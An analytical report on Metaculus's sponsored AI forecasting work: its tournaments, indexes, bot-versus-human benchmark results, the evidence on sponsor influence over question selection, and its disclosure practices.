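Metaculus and FLI started their workshop project with four scenarios set in 2030. About 20 people took part in the workshop they reported on, in teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster. On average, only five or six people forecast each question, and the organisers said the results had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that they could easily change. With five forecasters, the median is a single person's forecast. Such a forecast is a useful record of what a group of specialists thought after a discussion, but it is weak evidence about what will happen.

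### The RAND challenge

On October 1, 2025, Metaculus and the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, opened a contest for university students with $10,000 in prizes. In the rules, Metaculus describes the subject only as "policy-relevant questions" (Metaculus, 2025). On the registration page, it promised that students would help decision-makers anticipate future events, again without singling out AI. The contest is therefore better described as one on public policy than as a commission on AI.

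RAND also wanted recruits. The prizes included a year as a Pro Forecaster with the RAND Forecasting Initiative. When RAND announced the winners, it said it would contact selected participants about career opportunities. Six students shared $3,800 for comments that identified what would drive an outcome and how it should affect the forecast. Such comments may be as informative as the scores to a research organisation looking for analysts, because a student can score well by copying the crowd.

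### Turning 21 answers into one number

Metaculus has an eight-question index on readiness for AGI. In July 2025 it also announced an AI Diffusion Index, which has 21 questions on how quickly society will take up AI through 2030.

The simplest way to combine the weighted questions is to average them. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance to a new safety law and a 20% chance to a reliable way of controlling AGI. If the law has a weight of 3 and the control method has a weight of 1, the index is (3 × 80 + 1 × 20) ÷ 4 = 65. Swapping the weights lowers it to 35, so the same forecasts can make the world look fairly well prepared or not.

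Numeric questions have to be rescaled before they can be combined with yes-or-no questions. To combine the share of workers who use AI with the chance of a new law, for example, someone has to decide which share counts as 0 and which as 100. Questions where "yes" is bad news also have to count in reverse.

Any average of readiness also has the problem that strength in one area may not make up for a failure in another. If safety required both the law and the control method, and the two were independent, the chance of having both would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, far below either average. This is less of a problem for a diffusion index, since rapid adoption in hospitals can offset slow adoption in schools. Both indexes are more useful for noticing a change, which readers can trace to particular questions, than for judging whether 65 is a good score.

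### Has a client used a forecast to make a decision?

Metaculus tells prospective clients that it helps organisations make better decisions. Its two featured case studies, on the research agencies' budgets and on Our World in Data, describe what the forecasters predicted but not what anyone did as a result. Nobody appears to have published a case in which a Metaculus client made a particular decision about AI differently because of a forecast.

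The public evidence consists of testimonials and statements of intent. Asked about reactions to the labour hub, Garg told Sarlin and Kornell that people were immediately trying to work out how to use it, and that there was a lot of interest in regional forecasts. Garg didn't name a governor, college or donor who had changed a plan. The interview was within days or weeks of the launch, so it was too early for much more evidence.

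RAND makes a stronger claim in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, where it tells applicants that their forecasts will give researchers and policymakers insights that inform decisions. But this is a recruitment advertisement, concerns RAND's own platform, and gives no example.

In the magazine Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus thinks it entirely possible that only bettors use prediction markets, and suggests judging demand by whether companies, the media and policymakers want the forecasts. By that standard the hub has done reasonably well, since two philanthropic organisations backed it and policy and education podcasts covered it. This interest doesn't show that anyone acted on the forecasts.

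Clients may act on the forecasts they buy even though there are no public cases of it. Some of Metaculus's work is on private questions, and a client may have good reason to keep both the forecast and the decision secret. Forecasts are also usually one of many influences on a decision, so even the client may not know what it would have done without them. Habryka's claim that forecasts of AI's arrival have moved a lot of charitable money is hard to verify for the same reason, and it concerns such forecasts in general, not commissioned ones.

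A client could make a forecast's effect easier to see by writing down its plans before looking at the forecast. A state government might decide in advance to expand retraining for programmers if the crowd gave more than a 30% chance of their losing a fifth of their jobs by 2030, to leave the programme alone if the chance was below 10%, and to keep watching in between. In December the crowd put the chance at a little over 25%, so the state would have kept watching.

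## Why did funders also pay to test AI systems as forecasters?

Most sponsors pay Metaculus to forecast what will happen. In 2024, after calling for ways to test AI agents on real-world tasks, Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to measure how well language models forecast compared with people. A forecast of petrol prices was as useful for this as one about AI, because the aim was to learn about the systems making the forecasts.

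Forecasting is a good way to test AI systems because a system has to find information, understand how the world works and judge how sure to be, which are the abilities that Metaculus' *FutureEval* lists. Forecasting also remains useful as a test, unlike exams such as MMLU, because new questions open every week and developers can't train a model on answers that nobody knows yet.

The results could also help settle an argument about how capable AI will become. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that people have nearly reached that limit. Their view gains support if bots catch up with the best forecasters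 and then stop improving, but if bots go well past them, human ability may not be a limit in other skills either.

### Prizes, credits and a new name

Metaculus opened the contest, the AI Forecasting Benchmark, in July 2024 as four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes. The prizes totaled $120,000, less than a quarter of the grant. Only bots could forecast, though anyone could read the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits that competitors could use to run the companies' models, and Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered credits from both again in spring 2026. Metaculus tests both companies' models, among others.

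On February 12, 2026, Metaculus renamed the programme FutureEval. It covers the bot tournaments, the Pros' forecasts and a leaderboard of major AI models, which Metaculus runs with one fixed prompt. Prizes now total about $175,000 a year. The main tournament pays $50,000 every four months, and a smaller one, MiniBench, pays $1,000 every two weeks.

### Ten bots against ten Pros

From January to April 2026, Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer. Developers could improve their bots during the season but couldn't help with individual forecasts. The 327 questions covered subjects from Tesla's deliveries to OpenAI's IPO filing, and 297 of them counted.

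Each week Metaculus gave ten Pros a random selection of these questions, of which 99 counted in total. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the forecasts and discussion from the bots, which could otherwise have copied the best human answers. The Pros had far more time, but the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they sometimes had newer information.

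Metaculus then formed a team from the ten best bots, judging them only on questions that the Pros didn't get. Choosing them by their results on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on a yes/no question, and the average of their probability curves on a numeric question.

The head-to-head score for a yes/no question is 100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the Pros give an event a 75% chance and the bots give it 60%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, the bots gave 40% to the correct outcome and the Pros gave 25%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = +47. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative average means the Pros were more accurate.

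### Why not test on past events?

Testing on past events, or backtesting, is much faster because the answers are already available. But a model may have read about the outcome in its training data, or a web search may turn up an article written after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited by Metaculus, measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the answer.

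Even a small amount of leaked information can decide a close comparison. In a backtest, a system called the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). Its makers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Knowing the answers to 3% of the questions would be enough to produce that lead, and a system that reads many search results per question could easily find leaked answers to that many.

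Questions about the future avoid the problem, but they can't be scored until the answers are known. The spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, so the scores measure skill at forecasting weeks or months ahead.

### From a clear defeat to a near draw

The table shows the bot team's results in all six comparisons. The last column converts each average score into a typical gap between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

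| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability compared with the Pros' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
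| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The first four results show how easily a sample of about 100 questions can be misleading. Metaculus headlined its report after the second season "Bots Are Closing The Gap" and its report after the third "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". It later acknowledged that the bots' true level might have been about −15 the whole time, which lies inside all four intervals.

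The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026, however, don't overlap, so luck with the questions is very unlikely to explain all of the change between them. Metaculus gives no comparison with Pros for autumn 2025, so it's unclear how suddenly the bots improved.

The improvement comes partly from better models and partly from the software around them, called a scaffold or harness, which can make a model search repeatedly, criticise its own draft and average several forecasts. In early 2025, a simple Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o1 model won the bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's simple bots came 18th out of 173, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten. The tournaments therefore now measure how well a skilled developer can make a model forecast, while the leaderboard with the fixed prompt is closer to a test of the model itself.

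*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported on September 2 that the Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a split that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. The average score was close to zero because the bots often won by larger margins than the Pros did. So the Pros were probably still better on a typical spring question, even though the average score didn't show a clear difference between the teams.

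The bots did best on numeric questions, averaging +3.47. They averaged −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from groups this small. Its site also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst mistakes.

For the summer season, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The interval in the table follows from that p-value. The improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). In the individual rankings, Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

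These samples are large enough to rule out a gap as wide as the one in mid-2025, but too small to show who is ahead. With the variation seen in spring, Metaculus would need more than 800 shared questions to cut the margin of error to 1.25 points, the size of the spring gap. The Pros also use language models in their work, so the human side of the comparison already includes some AI.

Adding more bots to a team doesn't help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made its forecasts worse. A sponsor who pooled every available bot, much as Metaculus pools its human users, would have scored slightly worse against the Pros than the ten-bot teams did in 2024.

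### A second test with older human forecasts

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different test. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median (p = 0.41), and so were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the platform questions, Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

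The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to use statistics to compare them with AI systems that later answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had also worked mostly alone, although they usually discuss and update their forecasts. Metaculus's design avoids both problems. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the argument because it sells human forecasting, cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus as evidence. The spring result, published six weeks later, showed that most of that lead had disappeared.

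ForecastBench also shows forecasters the platform's current price or crowd forecast for each platform question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against that figure. It found that 442 did significantly worse than someone who copied the figure, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters saw the figure too, so parity between them and the AI systems on these questions may partly reflect a starting point that both got from a human crowd.

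Metaculus has up-to-date human forecasts but few shared questions, while ForecastBench has many more questions but old human forecasts. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement makes near-parity on short-term questions more believable than either result would alone. The tests may share some competitors, though, since a bot called "cassi" came sixth in Metaculus's spring tournament.

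### Is a human crowd still worth paying for?

The main argument against paying human forecasters is cost. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes getting a forecast from FutureSearch's system in five minutes for $8. He compares this with paying human superforecasters tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of research. At $8 each, forecasts for the 93 questions in Metaculus's labour tournament would cost about $750, compared with $35,000 in prizes plus the Pros' pay.

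Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can compete, including de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. In 2025, de Neufville thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, de Neufville judged that they were close and estimated that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first.

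But both tests mix AI with many other subjects, and good general forecasters have repeatedly misjudged AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. AI appears to have solved one in September, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd found that AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress, but by less.

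On questions about AI, a bot that matches superforecasters may only reproduce their mistakes more cheaply. A sponsor that still pays for human forecasts therefore has more reason to pay people who know the field than a general crowd, which no longer has an obvious advantage over bots on short-term questions.

Human forecasters may also still be worth paying to answer conditional questions, such as how many jobs there will be if AI progress stalls. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to more recently thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement.

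Bots may also depend on the human forecasters they would replace. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the platforms' prices and 68.1 with them, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. More advanced bots do their own research and probably depend less on the price, but a sponsor who stopped paying for human forecasts could still make the bots worse. Metaculus would also need to keep paying some Pros to find out whether the bots were still as good as people.

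Neither AI forecasters nor human crowds have much of a track record on questions about distant or unusual events. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty that slows AI down and uses cryptography to check what data centres are doing. FutureSearch answered 1% and Preseen 2.2%. A human crowd's answer would have been just as hard to check. Alexander's movement was putting much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty. He doubted that AI forecasters were good at this kind of question, so he didn't give up on the treaty.

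## Do sponsors decide which AI questions are asked?

A sponsor can influence what Metaculus asks about AI by choosing a subject, supplying questions, picking advisers and judges, or offering prizes that draw forecasters' attention. It can also pay the platform's general costs, which gives Metaculus a reason to consider the sponsor's concerns. None of this necessarily changes the answers, since a foundation could choose every question in a tournament and still get forecasts it dislikes.

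### How sponsors can influence the questions

The evidence of sponsors' influence is clearest in the choice of subjects. When Open Philanthropy hired Hypermind to work on the AI Progress tournament, it named four themes, and the tournament's questions fell into four matching groups.

The Chinese AI Chips tournament, which opened on December 6, 2023, was built around the interests of a research partner. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) describes its purpose as supporting the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, and promoting more effective US policy. *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* lists a question about how much of Nvidia's revenue would come from China. A US official deciding on export controls would want to know that, while an adviser to a Chinese chip maker might have asked how soon the US would lift the controls.

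Sponsors seem to have less control over individual questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned Arb Research's list, but Arb's researchers wrote it and a Metaculus analyst adapted part of it. Fewer than 20 of its hundreds of items became new Metaculus questions. Other sources of questions were not sponsors. christian credited Harvard students with the 2024 benchmark questions, and according to *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series with Timothy B. Lee*, Lee's writing inspired the questions in that series.

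There is little evidence that sponsors influence questions through advisers and judges. Half of the AI Progress tournament's advisory board came from OpenAI, which wasn't the sponsor, and nobody appears to have published who picked the board. Showing influence would require knowing who chose the advisers and which questions changed on their advice.

Prizes matter because forecasters have limited time. A commenter on *Predicting Open Phil Grants* called their effort a commons, a shared resource that each new question dilutes. In theory, a sponsor with prize money can therefore take attention away from other subjects. In October 2024, however, little of the prize money for human forecasters went to AI. Metaculus' *Tournaments* listed ten active tournaments with $57,500 in prizes:

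| Tournament | Prizes |
|---|---:|
| Biosecurity | $25,000 |
| Forecasting Our World in Data | $20,000 |
| Climate Tipping Points | $5,000 |
| Space | $5,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten contest | $2,500 |
| Five others, including Chinese AI Chips | $0 |

Only three of the 30 measures in the Our World in Data tournament concerned AI or computing. Metaculus was also running its contest for bots, with $30,000 in prizes each quarter, but people couldn't submit their own forecasts to it.

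Large prizes don't guarantee many forecasters either. No question in the $35,000 labour tournament had more than 63 forecasters in December 2026. About 1,900 people had answered a question on the arrival of general AI, but that question has been open much longer. In a June 2026 list from Metaculus, a question on whether governments would nationalise any of several AI companies had three forecasters.

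General support is the hardest route to assess. It makes up 95% of what Open Philanthropy awarded Metaculus. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for it was that better forecasts were needed in areas relevant to its own work, including AI and biosecurity. Metaculus's six primary focus areas are science, technology, health, geopolitics, AI and effective altruism. It tells users that proposals on other subjects get lower priority, especially if they need a lot of work from moderators.

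This is consistent with Metaculus paying attention to what its main funder cares about, but shared interests could also explain it. A co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped create Metaculus, and the site had questions about AI by January 2019, six months before Open Philanthropy's first contract. A funder worried about AI has good reason to pick a platform that already covers it.

Comparing AI's share of new questions before and after the $5.5 million grant of May 2022 could help separate the two explanations. Coefficient Giving's closure of its Forecasting Fund may provide a second test. If Metaculus has to apply to an AI fund for its next grant, and AI's share of new questions then rises, the case for sponsor influence will be stronger.

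### Counting the AI series by origin

The table roughly sorts the 13 AI question series that Metaculus listed in mid-2026 by where their questions came from, based on their titles, descriptions and launch announcements.

| Origin | Series | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No sponsor or partner named | AI Demonstrations, Business of AI, AI Technical Benchmarks, AI Safety, AI in China, AI Training and Compute | 305 | 76% |
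| Research that Open Philanthropy paid for | Future of AI, Conditional Trees | 29 | 7% |
| Other outside partner | AI 2027, Epoch AI Robotics, Understanding AI | 33 | 8% |
| Unclear | Five Years After AGI, Situational Awareness | 35 | 9% |

Sponsors had a direct part in very few of the AI questions in series, which have no prize pools. They usually pay for tournaments instead. Three tournaments add 231 questions, for a total of 633 entries: Forecasting AI Progress (111), the labour tournament (93) and Chinese AI Chips (27). Sponsors backed 233 of the 633, or 37%, counting the two series based on research that Open Philanthropy paid for. Adding the tournaments lowers the share with no named sponsor or partner from 76% to 48%.

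The count combines questions written by staff and users, because the big series contain both and their descriptions don't distinguish between the two. Metaculus analyst Will Aldred has written AI questions, as have users such as romeodean and elifland.

Overlap between tournaments is a bigger problem. DerMannOhneEigenschaften's question about Western chip makers belongs to both Chinese AI Chips and AI in China, and Metaculus's description of AI in China names no partner. If all 27 questions from the IAPS tournament are also in AI in China, they make up 69% of its 39 entries. The "no sponsor or partner named" row could therefore include many questions that began with a partner.

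The count also leaves out the 29 questions in Metaculus's two AI indexes, questions that belong to no series, and private work for clients. It can't show whether staff write questions with a funder in mind. It is best read as evidence of who openly supplied or paid for the questions.

### Which subjects are thin?

None of the 41 series titles mentions bias, copyright, privacy or jobs. China is the only country with its own AI series. Metaculus has asked about the EU AI Act and the French cloud company OVH, but no series is devoted to AI in Europe, India, Africa or Latin America. Individual questions on these subjects may exist, so the titles can only suggest where coverage is thin.

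The gap on copyright is especially puzzling. Metaculus knew about the subject, because it held an event called "Does Generative AI Infringe Copyright?", which is listed on the EA Forum's topic page *Metaculus*. Court rulings and settlements also have dates and public records, which makes them easier to turn into questions than many of the events Metaculus does ask about. Questions about bias are harder to write because they have to specify which measure of fairness counts. A hiring system can accept equal shares of men and women and still make more mistakes about one group.

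These gaps may have causes other than sponsors. Any user can propose a question about copyright, and the lack of a series may mean that few users wanted one or that moderators gave such proposals low priority. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of rejected proposals.

Metaculus's questions about labour show how much difference a sponsor can make. Metaculus had asked some questions about automation before 2026, and it discussed AI and the economy at the Threshold 2030 conference. Then Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation backed a tournament with 93 questions on jobs, wages and education, more than in any of the AI series. Sponsors can quickly get questions asked on a neglected subject, but questions on subjects without a wealthy backer may take longer to appear.

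### Forecasting the funder's own spending

On July 5, 2021, a user named Charles opened Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021), about grants in 2025. It closed on May 31, 2025 with a median of $75.5 million from 23 forecasters. The middle half of their forecast ran from $45.7 million to $119 million. A later copy of Charles's question page also shows forecasts for 2030:

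| Grants in 2030 | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All causes | $891 million | $464 million to $1.6 billion | 19 |
| AI risk | $142 million | $64.2 million to $395 million | 20 |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | $42.3 million | $25.1 million to $67.9 million | 14 |

The crowd expected AI risk to receive roughly 16% of all grants, more than three times as much as biosecurity. The 16% figure is only a guide because it is based on medians from slightly different groups of people.

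*Predicting Open Phil Grants* explains why these forecasts would be useful. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz intended to give away their fortunes within their lifetimes, but Open Philanthropy was then granting only about $280 million a year. Charities and researchers could plan better if they knew when spending would rise and which causes would benefit.

The funder, however, knows far more about its own plans than the crowd does. *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources* recommends giving much more weight to an internal projection from Open Philanthropy, and says forecasters would probably move towards one if they saw it.

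The funder can also affect the answer by how it categorizes its grants. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy listed a $10.08 million award to the Forecasting Research Institute under forecasting, although much of the institute's work concerns AI. If the question's answer depends on the funder's categories, listing that award under AI risk would have raised the total by 13% of the crowd's median forecast. Coefficient Giving now makes forecasting grants through its AI fund, so a similar grant could count towards AI in 2030.

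These questions let users forecast the spending of Open Philanthropy, one of Metaculus's funders. This is only mild evidence of independence, because the questions were unlikely to embarrass the funder. A tougher question would be whether an outside review will conclude that the grants to Metaculus were worth the money.

### Have sponsors influenced the answers?

A sponsor could affect a forecast without telling anyone what to enter. It could give a question too narrow a range of possible answers, recruit forecasters who share its views, or define an alarming outcome so loosely that lesser events count. Its employees could also forecast, although a few of them would barely move the median of a large crowd.

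The best available test comes from Prieto's analysis of the AI Progress tournament, which found that the crowd underestimated benchmark scores. If Open Philanthropy's worries about AI had pushed the forecasts towards rapid progress, the crowd should have overestimated them. The crowd did overestimate computing power and paper counts, but those errors have ordinary explanations, such as the shortage of graphics cards.

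When the labour tournament launched, its sponsors and Metaculus drew attention to large expected job losses. Within seven weeks, the forecast loss for the three worst-hit occupations had halved. Sponsors who controlled the forecasts would have had little reason to let that happen.

Neither case rules out sponsors affecting answers, but nobody appears to have published evidence that one did. Sponsors more obviously influence which forecasts people hear about. People were more likely to hear about the labour hub's launch figures than the later revisions.

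### Who chooses the questions elsewhere?

On betting markets, trading demand largely determines which questions survive. A former top forecaster on Manifold, whom readers call Marcus, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that most of the activity on these markets isn't very useful. Marcus puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with many bets on basketball players' statistics and on whether bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes.

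Markets work poorly for distant questions, even when people disagree about the answer. Suppose a safe investment earns 4% a year, and a market offers "yes" and "no" shares on an event. In ten years, the "yes" share pays $1 if the event has happened, and the "no" share pays $1 if it hasn't. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely should pay at most 0.7 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or 47 cents, for the "yes" share. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely should pay at most 34 cents for the "no" share. Together they offer 81 cents, which doesn't cover the $1 payout, so they don't trade. The exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' money.

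Conditional questions also do badly. Alexander notes that a market must refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and that these questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute adds in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* that traders have little reason to explain their forecasts, because an explanation gives away information they could profit from.

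Sponsors can pay for all these neglected questions. The chip tournament runs until 2033, the Future of AI series until 2048, and the Our World in Data questions until 2122. Few traders would tie up money for that long to forecast annual investment in AI companies.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which research teams competed to answer questions the agency set, mostly about world politics. A government can ask exactly what its officials need to know, but its priorities then shape the list of questions as much as a foundation's would.

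In the comments on Tereick's 2024 announcement, one person argued that the questions policymakers want answered are usually more boring than those on public platforms and probably shouldn't be public. Another asked whether officials read the forecasts on INFER, the platform for policymakers that Open Philanthropy had supported, and whether the people choosing its questions understood the policy options. Ordinary forecasters on the site couldn't tell whether either was true.

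Researchers can also pick questions themselves with little work. An organiser of AI Digest's yearly survey wrote in a reply to Marcus's post on LessWrong that the 2026 edition took 18 hours to set up, plus an estimated 20 to 60 hours from helpers. The organiser mainly wanted to find out how fast AI was progressing compared with expectations and to identify accurate forecasters. They thought the project was only just worth doing.

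AI forecasters could weaken sponsors' control over which questions are asked. If a forecast costs $8, someone interested in copyright can buy one without finding a foundation to fund it or a crowd to make it. But the buyer still has to know which questions matter, and AI systems have a poor record on questions about AI.

### Is forecasting worth the money?

Marcus estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Open Philanthropy's awards to Metaculus would be about 12% of that. Marcus compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose supporters go looking for problems it could solve, and thinks it still attracts money because predicting things is fun and part of the movement's culture. Other charitable work has saved lives or freed hens from cages, and Marcus thinks forecasting should have comparable results after so much spending.

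A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, partly agreed. The representative thought that platforms and research had received too much funding, and that a few hundred thousand dollars would be reasonable to maintain core platforms like Metaculus as a public good, far less than the $2.75 million Metaculus received in April 2024. But the Swift Centre also reported working with leading AI companies and advising a British minister's team, and argued that funders had neglected this kind of direct help.

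The Forecasting Research Institute's head gave the fullest defence in the reply to Marcus, describing influence on AI companies' safety policies and on US national security officials, most of it confidential. In one public example, forecasts from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that most existing AI benchmarks would soon be too easy partly inspired the funder, Coefficient Giving, to invite proposals for better ones.

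The institute depends on grants from the same funder, and Marcus warned that people whose jobs involve forecasting will tend to overrate it. The confidential examples may still be true, but this is a reason to check them, and only the institute's funders have been able to. The examples also concern the institute's own studies, so they don't help much in judging whether Metaculus's public questions have changed anyone's decisions.

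One reader of the same EA Forum post thought the institute's defence would be almost empty without its arguments about AI, and concluded that funders should judge this kind of forecasting against other work on AI safety. The institute largely accepted the comparison, since most of its funding had gone to AI projects or to automating forecasting. Another reader asked whether forecasting is useful only for AI or whether most of the interest has simply gone to AI. This reader pointed out that the leader of a charity in another field might not know whom to ask for a forecast.

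Funders and forecasters from one community may keep asking questions based on that community's view of AI. In the 2024 debate, Eli Lifland was relatively excited about questions that would expose disagreements within the AI safety movement. After someone objected that this was too tribal, Lifland suggested including anyone who had thought deeply about the future of AI. A narrow focus can still make sense if that community will be the one using the forecasts, as Ozzie Gooen argued when defending forecasts made mainly to help effective altruists. It becomes a problem when others take the questions as a balanced list of what matters about AI.

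Paying for a list of questions doesn't guarantee much influence either, because people may not use the answers. Open Philanthropy chose the subject of the AI Progress tournament, but Lifland thought the tournament had attracted few forecasters, wasn't enjoyable and had probably improved almost no important decisions.

### What Metaculus discloses

Metaculus usually names its partners on the pages of joint projects. The chip tournament's page names IAPS and states its policy aims. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) acknowledges the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Metaculus tests.

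Metaculus is less open about funding further removed from the questions. In its description of the Future of AI series, it thanks Arb's four researchers but doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy commissioned their list. Readers have to go to Open Philanthropy's own website to find the five awards from Open Philanthropy, Metaculus's largest known funder. Metaculus staff reviewed the page about the 2019 contract before Open Philanthropy published it, which may have helped prevent mistakes but also means the description isn't fully independent.

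A few additions would make influence much easier to measure:

- Each question page could show who first proposed the question, who paid for it and whether a sponsor commented on a draft. Pages already name the question's author, who may have adapted someone else's idea.
- Metaculus could publish the number of proposals it accepts and rejects on each subject.
- A yearly summary could divide prize money and paid forecasters' hours by subject.
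- Funders could publish any requirement in a general grant to cover particular subjects, or state that there was none.
- Sponsors' employees could mark their forecasts on questions that their employer paid for, so that others could recalculate the median without them.

Acceptance figures would be especially useful for separating moderators' choices from users' interests. If users proposed 200 questions on AI and 300 on other subjects, and moderators accepted 100 and 75 of them respectively, AI's share would rise from 40% of proposals to 57% of accepted questions. Selection by Metaculus would account for that increase. If the share stayed at 40%, users' interests would better explain the number of AI questions. Comparing these figures before and after a large grant would show whether moderators' choices had changed.

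Metaculus could do most of this without naming confidential clients. If it published a yearly count of private questions by subject, readers could see whether AI makes up a larger share of its paid work than of its public site.
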